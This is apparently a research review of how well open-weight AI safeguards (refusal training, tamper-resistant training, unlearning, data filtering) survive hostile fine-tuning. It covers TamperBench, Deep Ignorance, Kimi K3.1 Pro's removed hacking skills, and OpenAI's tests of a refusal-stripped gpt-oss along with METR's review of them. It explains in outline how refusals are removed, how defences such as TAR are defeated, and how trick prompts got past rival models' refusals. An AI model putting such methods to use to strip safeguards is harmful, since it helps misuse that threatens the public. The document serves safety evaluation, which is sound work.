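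Tampering with a model also helps estimate what prompt attacks could get out of it. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a secret prompt attack supplied by the UK AI Security Institute on 60. If fine-tuning can't recover a skill, prompts that nobody has thought of yet probably can't either. The study covers only one 8-billion-parameter base model, though, so the exact margins may not carry over to others.

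### Have newer defences done better?

Defences still appear much weaker when outside researchers test them than when their inventors do. In their review of the field, Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence often report that it resists hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many fail within dozens.

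Several hundred steps can be cheap. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps cost about $200 in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of small models with filtered training data. At that rate, several hundred steps would cost less than $20. Each step costs more on a large model, and the post's author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

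In the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 models, five of which had published defences built in. For each combination of model and tampering, they searched 40 attack settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. All 21 models ended above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

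They also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models of 8 billion parameters. On the two models that already had safety training, four of the defences changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04. The results were better when the researchers weakened the attack to at most 64 steps and made only 2% of the training examples harmful. Against this weaker attack, a tuned version of a defence named Booster reduced harmfulness on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama 3 8B, harmfulness was still 0.41 with Booster, and against the full-strength attack no tuned defence got any model below 0.82. Data that is 2% harmful looks more like a company's messy training set than a criminal's work, so such defences may be worth having against accidents.

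TamperBench tested refusals, but *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports a similar outcome for unlearning. It tested a range of well-known unlearning methods, and none prevented fine-tuning on hazardous biology text from restoring the knowledge once enough training speeds were tried.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) offers a convincing explanation of why defences that look good in one paper fail in the next. It examines fifteen defences and finds that each is built on limited assumptions about the attacker. Some protect the model against small changes to its weights, and some, such as TAR, train it against a short simulated attack. Others try to tie harmful skills to useful ones, so that recovering the harmful skills ruins the model. After release, an attacker can keep training until the model has changed more than the defence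 was designed to handle. The developer can't respond with more training, because the defence has to be finished before the weights are released.

To test this, they applied six of the defences to four models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples, making three passes through the data at each of three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest speed, the defended models' harmfulness scores finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's on the same 0-to-1 scale. The one real exception was a defence named VAA, which kept harmfulness low on Zephyr throughout, though not on the other models. In some other runs, the attacker recovered harmful behaviour only by damaging the model's general ability, which is at least a partial success for the defence.

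Newer methods are meant to address this criticism. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which trains the model against much longer attacks than is practical with TAR. It calculates the shift in the weights that a long attack causes, then reuses that shift for many rounds of defensive training. According to the abstract, PATCHER cut attack success by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three benchmarks, compared with the next-best method. All three figures come from attacks that used one set of harmful data. With a different set, attack success on the first benchmark fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. The main tests also used a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

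Unlearning has also improved against small attacks. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model with standard unlearning went back up to 63% on the biology questions after relearning from 60 examples, while one with the paper's added protection reached only 36%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery than earlier methods, with general knowledge intact. These are the developers' own results, though, and TAR's first results were more impressive than either. The 60-example attack also used fewer than half the examples that Che and colleagues allowed in theirs.

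The best estimate is therefore still that a current defence withstands several hundred steps when people other than its developers test it. Stephen Casper co-wrote the review that gives this figure, as well as TamperBench and the study of 65 models, so these sources are not entirely independent. But Qi's and Zloczower's groups reached much the same conclusion without him.

### What a credible test would look like

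Qi and colleagues draw a useful analogy to burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is unbreakable. A developer could make a similar claim about a model, such as that its accuracy on biology questions stays below 35% after full or LoRA fine-tuning on any public data, for up to 5,000 steps and $1,000 of computing, in the worst of ten runs.

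The stated attack budget needs to go well beyond what the defence was trained against. Zloczower and colleagues cite an old rule from research on attacks against image classifiers and other models that testers should double the length of the attack and check that it doesn't do any better. If it does, the test stopped too early. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, helps by measuring safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, so a tester can see whether a safeguard is holding or slowly failing.

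Testing a safeguard against one kind of attack is not enough, even if the attack is long. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared RMU with another unlearning method, NPO. RMU lost much less of its effect when the model was fine-tuned on unrelated tasks or compressed, but NPO did slightly better against direct relearning of the hazardous material, so which is more durable depends on the attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that people who run a model themselves may not need to fine-tune it, since they can manipulate its prompts or activations, which takes fewer resources. At least one attack should also be designed for the particular defence by someone who understands how it works. Qi and colleagues did this with TAR. They noticed that it worked mainly by making the first few steps of training unstable, and the protection largely disappeared once the training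 was steadier.

Testers then need to run each attack several times and report the worst result next to the average. They also need to measure the model's general ability before the attack, to check whether the defence has ruined the model, and again afterwards, to check whether the attack has. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on how much ability a model could lose, one attack on Qwen3 8B produced high harmfulness scores from a model whose general knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%. A model in that state would agree to help with a weapon but probably couldn't provide useful help.

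Someone other than the inventor should do all this, because outsiders have so often found what inventors missed. Inventors can miss attacks even when they test in good faith. Tamirisa and colleagues added attacks to their list as they found ones that broke early versions of TAR. This is good practice, but it means they had already developed the final version against the attacks they could think of.

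The last thing to measure is what the attacker would do otherwise. Tamirisa and colleagues set their upper limit at a large fraction of the cost of training a model, on the grounds that an attacker with that much money could train one without safeguards. Most attackers have a far cheaper option, which is to download a different open-weight model and fine-tune that. A safeguard can only raise an attacker's costs as far as the cheapest alternative:

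cost to the attacker = the smaller of (cost of removing the safeguard, cost of getting the same capability from another model)

If it costs $50,000 to break a safeguard but only $5,000 to train a rival model to the same capability in the missing subject, the safeguard adds at most $5,000 to the attacker's costs. For the protected versions of Llama 3 8B in these experiments, the added cost is close to zero, since anyone can still download the ordinary version. Testers should therefore spend the same budget on the best unprotected model available as on the release candidate, and compare the two. The safeguard's durability makes little difference if the unprotected model performs just as well, but if that model falls well short, testers should judge the safeguard by the cost of removing it.

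## Is leaving dangerous material out of training any different?

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training start from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Data filtering keeps the model from learning it, so an attacker has no safeguard to strip and has to supply the missing knowledge, either by fine-tuning or in the prompt.

A filtered model may also work out some of the missing material from the biology or programming it did learn. Filters miss some material too, and a model may learn from what remains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages.

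### The strongest evidence for filtering

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, is the main reason to think that filtering lasts. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). One model saw all the data. For the others, they built a filter with two stages:

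1. A blocklist flags any document that contains at least two terms from a long list. Another language model drew up the list from 24,453 biology papers that accompany the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The blocklist flagged about 8.4% of the documents in the main training set.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the flagged documents and lets the harmless ones through.

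The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist flagged. Even the full filter used less than 1% as much computation as training did.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. They then fine-tuned the models on the same biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after training.

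I would put more weight on a second experiment, which fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. TAR and RepNoise failed this kind of test. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, but scores quickly recovered in models protected by circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting. So filtering seems to leave the knowledge out, whereas most unlearning only hides it.

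But the blocklist, the test questions and the attack all drew on closely related material. A developer filtering for real threats would find it harder to know which terms matter. The models were also weak by current standards, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of the standard biology questions right.

Ten thousand steps is not much, as the researchers say. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing for one such attack at about $50. The $200 in the Effective Altruism Forum post is closer to the price of all four attacks the researchers ran. Good training data may be the bigger obstacle. Even the harmless proxy datasets were expensive to build, and dangerous material should be harder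 to collect, though nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

### The missing papers can go in the prompt

Filtering does much less against someone who already has the right documents. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, like the unfiltered one, because they could use facts from the prompt that they had never learned in training.

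Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstract, so the researchers suggest combining it with filtering. But the combination also failed when they fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstract.

The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right paper could read it themselves, in which case the model adds little. That is fair when the answer is in one abstract, but less reassuring when a novice has forty papers and needs someone to explain how they fit together. A capable model may be good at explaining this, and leaving virology out of its training won't make it worse at reading the papers.

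### Other filters came off faster

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data for models with up to about 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen papers as well as a model trained on all the data. The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning that took.

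| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | Filtering single tokens | Filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Ordinary document filtering failed after about 100,000 tokens, roughly three thousand times fewer than the 300 million used to test the *Deep Ignorance* models. The two tests measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, without learning many facts, and a small unfiltered model is easy to match. Still, the 300-million-token figure clearly applies to only one filter and one test, so a developer can't assume it holds for a different model.

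The last column shows results for the new method in Glarou and Jaggi's paper. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, so that the model got worse at predicting them. At the largest model size, this made the knowledge 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did. General text prediction barely got worse, although the model lost somewhat more biology knowledge than with filtering alone. The advantage also grew with model size, which is encouraging, but restoring the knowledge still took only 2 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model was trained on.

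Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. The developers of two open models of this kind, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left out data on many viruses as a safeguard. The researchers trained their own models with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models noticeably worse at viral tasks and left their other abilities almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, then restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

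Some of the ability came back without any viral data. When the researchers trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. An unfiltered model given the same training still did better, so the viral data mattered. But filtering can't do much about ability that carries over from permitted subjects.

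### Why didn't it show in gpt-oss?

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the model's pretraining data for hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not. gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

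The likeliest explanation is that OpenAI removed too little. Suppose a developer drops half of its biology documents at random. A fact that appears in *n* of them survives in at least one with probability

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

which is already 98% when *n* is 6. Models usually need to see a fact more than once, so this overstates what they retain, but standard biology appears in far more than six documents. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove every document on its subject. The gpt-oss comparison also tells us little about the filter for hazardous material. OpenAI had built that filter for an earlier model, GPT-4o, and may have used it on o4-mini as well.

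Size alone probably isn't the reason, even though gpt-oss-120b is more than ten times larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models. At least among small models, filtering has more effect as size increases. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data with the medical content removed. At the largest size, filtering whole documents left a model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing. Filtering individual tokens, which also catches a medical sentence inside a harmless page, reduced that fraction to 1/7,000. But none of these models had reasoning training comparable to that of gpt-oss, and reasoning might fill some gaps that size alone would not.

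The tests differed too. *Deep Ignorance* measured whether a model could recall particular facts. OpenAI's biology tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed, and general scientific sense helps more with those tasks. OpenAI also had no copy of gpt-oss trained on the full data, so it was comparing two different models, which could easily hide a small effect from filtering.

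Wallace and colleagues also draw the hopeful conclusion that attackers may not gain much by restoring the other half of the data, since halving it made so little difference. That seems right for the biology data that OpenAI only reduced, but it doesn't follow for anything the hazard filter removed completely.

### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with hacking and published a comparison with and without the cut. The launch post on Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", the company's previous model, so the cut came late in training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced this to security material in the mid-training data (a selected set used after the main pretraining)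 and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The weights still contained whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

Moonshot then gave the models recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and allowed three attempts to turn each flaw into a working exploit. The scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

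| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cut | 90.5% |

Removing security material from training doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The rest of the improvement presumably came from better general programming skill or from security material that Moonshot missed. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works on precise facts found in a small set of documents but does little about broad tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking requires both facts about particular systems and ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

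DeepSeek's model, which is also open-weight, scores between the two builds. Moonshot says it did not want its release to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Compared with DeepSeek's model, K3.1 Pro meets that standard only with the cut. An attacker would need to recover only about five of the points lost to the cut to make it fail. Thinking Machines, which also judges its releases by what they add to existing open models, would face the same problem with any filter whose durability it hadn't tested.

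Nobody appears to have published such a test since the weights came out on November 4. Outsiders can't check the original scores either, because Moonshot hasn't published its benchmark. They could instead use ExploitBench, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) did. It also measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Running it on K3.1 Pro before and after fine-tuning on security data would show how durable the cut is. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so fine-tuning its successor would take a lot of hardware, but one well-equipped group could do it.

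### Storing the knowledge where it can be cut out

Several groups are trying to get the effect of filtering without throwing the data away. The idea is to train on everything but steer the dangerous knowledge into one part of the model, then delete that part before release. *Selective gradient masking*, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), does this by dividing the weights into a "forget" part and a "retain" part:

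1. When the model trains on dangerous text, the retain part stays fixed, so the new knowledge has to go into the forget part.
2. When it trains on other text, the forget part is set to zero, so the model learns to manage without it.
3. After training, the developer sets the forget part to zero for good.

This approach might also handle labelling mistakes better. Rathi and Radford note that a model trained this way could, in principle, learn from weak labels which material belongs together, whereas an ordinary filter lets a mislabelled document through.

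Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add separate modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module gave results close to those of filtering its subject out of the training data. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and keep the full model for vetted laboratories. The full model would also serve as an unmitigated version to test against, without the developer paying for a second training run. The module has to be absent from the published files, because users could turn it back on if it were only switched off.

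*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models, such as K3. These models contain many small networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The method trains new experts on the hazardous text and trains the old ones only on general text, so that the hazardous knowledge in the old experts "loses its support and decays". The developer can then remove the new experts. But the old knowledge may not have decayed, and most unlearning methods have failed to remove such knowledge, so fine-tuning tests matter more here than for methods that separate the knowledge from the start.

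### Credit, or just a lower score?

A developer should not give filtering any credit of its own, because its effect is already in the model's score. In the invented case, the limit was 20 and the model scored 41 without its refusals. Suppose the developer had filtered its biology data first, and the stripped model scored 15 instead. There are two consistent ways to do the sum:

- start from the unfiltered model and credit the filter: 41 − 26 = 15
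- start from the filtered model and credit nothing: 15 − 0 = 15

Starting from 15 and subtracting more because the developer had filtered would be a mistake. The second method is also more practical, because nobody has to train an unfiltered copy to find out how much the filter helped. A filter that changed nothing, as was apparently the case with OpenAI's halving, gets no credit.

A score of 15 is not yet enough to justify release. It comes from a model that has lost its refusals but has no relevant papers to consult and no training in the missing subject, and attackers can supply both. Testers should therefore give the stripped model documents and search tools, fine-tune it on the missing subject with a stated budget, and then combine the two, because that combination beat every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. If the score reaches 35 for $80, the filter has not kept the model under the limit.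 If it is still 17 after a well-funded attempt, the filter has worked, and the developer can use that score without adding any allowance for filtering.

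## What did OpenAI find when it stripped gpt-oss before release?

Before publishing the gpt-oss weights in 2025, OpenAI tested what the model could do after removing its refusals, training it further in biology and hacking, and letting it search the web. OpenAI judged that even these versions fell short of the capability level at which its policy requires extra safeguards, so it could publish gpt-oss without relying on the refusals.

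### Choosing what to test

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the release in March 2025. The company postponed it indefinitely in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. In August it published two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The stripping tests used gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that tests of an open-weight model should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's tests, consider this a key flaw because an attacker can modify the model before using it.

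The same idea appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy in force at the time. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, even if the model will be hosted. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI considers safeguards only after a model has reached High.

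### A well-funded attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. They assumed this attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

That is far more demanding than the attacks in most studies of safeguards, which often cost less than a few hundred dollars. But the upper limit is a little odd, because training gpt-oss-120b would also have cost a seven-figure sum. The model card says training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which comes to $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The assumption may still be right, since the final run is only part of the cost of developing a model, but this attacker's main obstacles would be expertise and data.

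The researchers did both kinds of malicious fine-tuning, removing refusals and raising dangerous capability. They worked with the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and few attackers could match that software. The paper only outlines the methods, and OpenAI did not release the resulting weights.

OpenAI found that it could easily remove the model's refusals with some extra training. The retrained model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI had used its latest safety training on gpt-oss, so carelessness doesn't explain why the refusals were easy to remove.

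### Strong on biology questions, weaker at fixing experiments

The effect was clearest on long-form questions that OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

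This is a real example of the two verdicts in the invented case. On the other three main tests, though, the released model seldom refused, because the questions are harmless substitutes for dangerous work. So how much a model's refusals appear to reduce its risk depends heavily on how alarming the test questions look.

The table combines the results from the paper and the model card.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
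|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon free response | Answer long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that are obscure to outsiders | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' most common answer) | Above the lower baseline, below the higher |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory protocol | 42% (median expert), 54% (higher baseline) | Below both |
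| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failures in unpublished protocols that experts have used themselves | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The shortfall on the last two tests mattered most for the release. OpenAI had noticed early on that the model was furthest from expert level at debugging protocols, so its researchers built extra training data for that skill, but the model still fell short. This evidence is relevant because someone trying to make a pathogen would presumably face failed experiments as well as gaps in their knowledge. It is indirect, though, because nobody tested whether novices could get further in a laboratory with the fine-tuned model.

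Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and from web browsing. This fits the earlier finding that refusals hide knowledge the model already has. An attacker with much less money could therefore probably achieve much of the same improvement, because stripped models and search tools are both easy to find. The model card leaves estimating the cost of such attacks to later work.

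### Hacking hardly improved

In cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The trained model scored slightly higher on these than the original, but within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3, a closed OpenAI model, according to the model card.

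The harder test used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and a model had to plan an attack and carry out the whole chain of steps. Every model, including gpt-oss, scored 0% without help. The two documents disagree about whether any model succeeded when given hints in the form of a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues write that all the models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", whereas the model card reports that none solved any scenario even with hints. The paper's results are for a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, which might explain the difference.

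Removing refusals made no difference on the cyber tasks, because the original model never refused them. Browsing didn't help much either. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. The original training had already covered the skills needed to avoid these mistakes, so brief extra training on hacking could improve them only a little.

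Repeated attempts might have helped an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but on a live network so many failures would probably attract attention.

### How good was the comparison with o3?

OpenAI had already rated o3 below High in biology and cybersecurity, so if the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below High as well.

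For biology, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that also did not refuse, so the comparison was reasonably fair. Gpt-oss scored one point higher on tacit knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. In four further tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models performed about equally on average, but SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough overall. "Below o3" is therefore a fair summary, though the margin was small.

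o3 was also close to the line itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the only one it had not beaten. OpenAI had also just treated another model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. Much of the case for calling gpt-oss safe to publish therefore rested on its difficulty with laboratory protocols.

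### The rival models had an easier test

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much risk beyond that of models people could already download. OpenAI gave this marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it can do little after publishing the weights. It compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the group in biology, but usually not by much. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. On the Gryphon questions, where the researchers used trick prompts to get around the rivals' refusals, its score was within the margin of error of all three. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do.

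Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison, which is that they did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. They therefore compared gpt-oss near its most dangerous with rivals that were probably well short of theirs. This works against OpenAI, because it makes gpt-oss seem to add more danger than it did. Where a rival already matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss without being fine-tuned itself, fine-tuning it could only have strengthened OpenAI's conclusion.

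On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin, both before and after fine-tuning. Laboratory troubleshooting was the skill that kept gpt-oss below the High capability threshold, but also the one where it added most to what was already available. Nobody tested whether the rivals would have caught up with the same training.

The result also depended on timing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests, even when DeepSeek's model could browse. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work, too late for SecureBio to test, but OpenAI's own follow-up found them competitive. So although gpt-oss had not become safer, the case for a small marginal risk was stronger in August than it would have been a few months earlier.

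Test scores don't capture all the risk a release adds. gpt-oss-120b can run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that how easy a model is to run or fine-tune could affect its marginal risk. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to High or Critical capability, so they want developers to consider absolute risk too.

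### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers saw details of the training data and an early draft of the paper, which included results from fine-tuning another model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the researchers.

METR's job was only to recommend improvements that OpenAI could make to the tests within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what could happen if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker retrained the model. It gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

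METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. It counts five of the urgent ones as implemented:

- check that the ProtocolQA results were sound
- add training data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely
- show how scores change when the model gets more attempts
- state what resources the attacker is assumed to have
- separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability

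Some of these changes improved the evidence. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also created TroubleshootingBench in response to the reviews, so that its conclusion about laboratory skills no longer depended on one test of published protocols.

The remaining urgent recommendation was to give clear criteria for rating a model High and to justify them. METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI explained why it kept ProtocolQA, but described the rating as a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

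Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 or a little worse, but they cannot check how far either model was from OpenAI's High threshold. This is the most serious weakness in the case for release. On the tacit knowledge test, for example, the fine-tuned model beat the 63% baseline but missed the 80% one, so whether it counts as expert depends on which baseline OpenAI chose. Even if a developer gives refusals no credit, it has a lot of discretion when it judges stripped weights by an unpublished standard.

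METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says the approval process changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with an earlier draft of the paper. The comparison concerned these criteria.

### Eight recommendations or nine?

METR says OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five on drawing out the model's abilities, two on extra tests and one on other information. The ninth is most likely the recommendation about criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR does not.

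OpenAI says in the model card that it received 22 recommendations from all three reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. This is a different count from the nine mentioned earlier, and the card gives no separate total for METR.

The two sets of figures can't both be counts of the same list. If 17 of the 22 recommendations were METR's, the other reviewers made only five, yet six of the 12 urgent ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or recorded their urgency differently. Either way, OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations and nearly all of METR's urgent ones.

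One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected was to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it provided a safety signal that the other tests did not. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have beaten the expert baseline on every test in the original set, and it would have been much harder to argue that gpt-oss was safe because it resembled o3.

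### Why OpenAI did not need to credit refusals

In terms of the earlier formula, OpenAI could set the credit for refusals to zero:

capability after fine-tuning < High, so capability − 0 < High

If the model is acceptable after an attacker has removed its refusals, it doesn't matter how long the refusals last. OpenAI also didn't need to count its data filtering separately, because the score already reflected it.

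However, this argument depends on how strong the attack was. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised the scores further. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, and commits the company to repeating its tests as techniques improve. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss if a later test goes badly, so a result just below the threshold is less reassuring than it would be for a hosted model.

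OpenAI did not promise to handle every future release this way. Wallace and colleagues say their study was not the final decision on risk, which also takes "available safeguards" into account. The gpt-oss release is a good precedent for testing stripped and fine-tuned weights, but it did not establish a rule that refusals never count in release decisions.

### What if the fine-tuned model had reached High?

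Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. The company has to show that it has dealt with every plausible known way of causing that harm. It can make any of three claims to show this, but none works well for weights that anyone can download.

The "robustness" claim is that malicious users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model. OpenAI lists refusal training, unlearning and data filtering as measures that could support it. But OpenAI had removed the refusals from gpt-oss, so fine-tuning was a known and plausible way around them. Unlearning or filtering might survive fine-tuning, but its effect would already have lowered the fine-tuned model's score. If that model still reached High, OpenAI could not claim robustness.

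"Usage monitoring" means catching misuse before it does too much damage, which OpenAI cannot do when the model runs on other people's computers. "Trust-based access" means limiting who gets the model. OpenAI lists releasing weights as one kind of access it could vary between users, so it could give the weights to vetted organisations, but that would not be an open release.

The framework also requires strong security controls for High models, including strictly limited access. Protecting a model's weights from thieves makes little sense if OpenAI then publishes them. A strict reading of the framework therefore rules out open release at High, but OpenAI never states this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, calls the misuse safeguards "fine directions" but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

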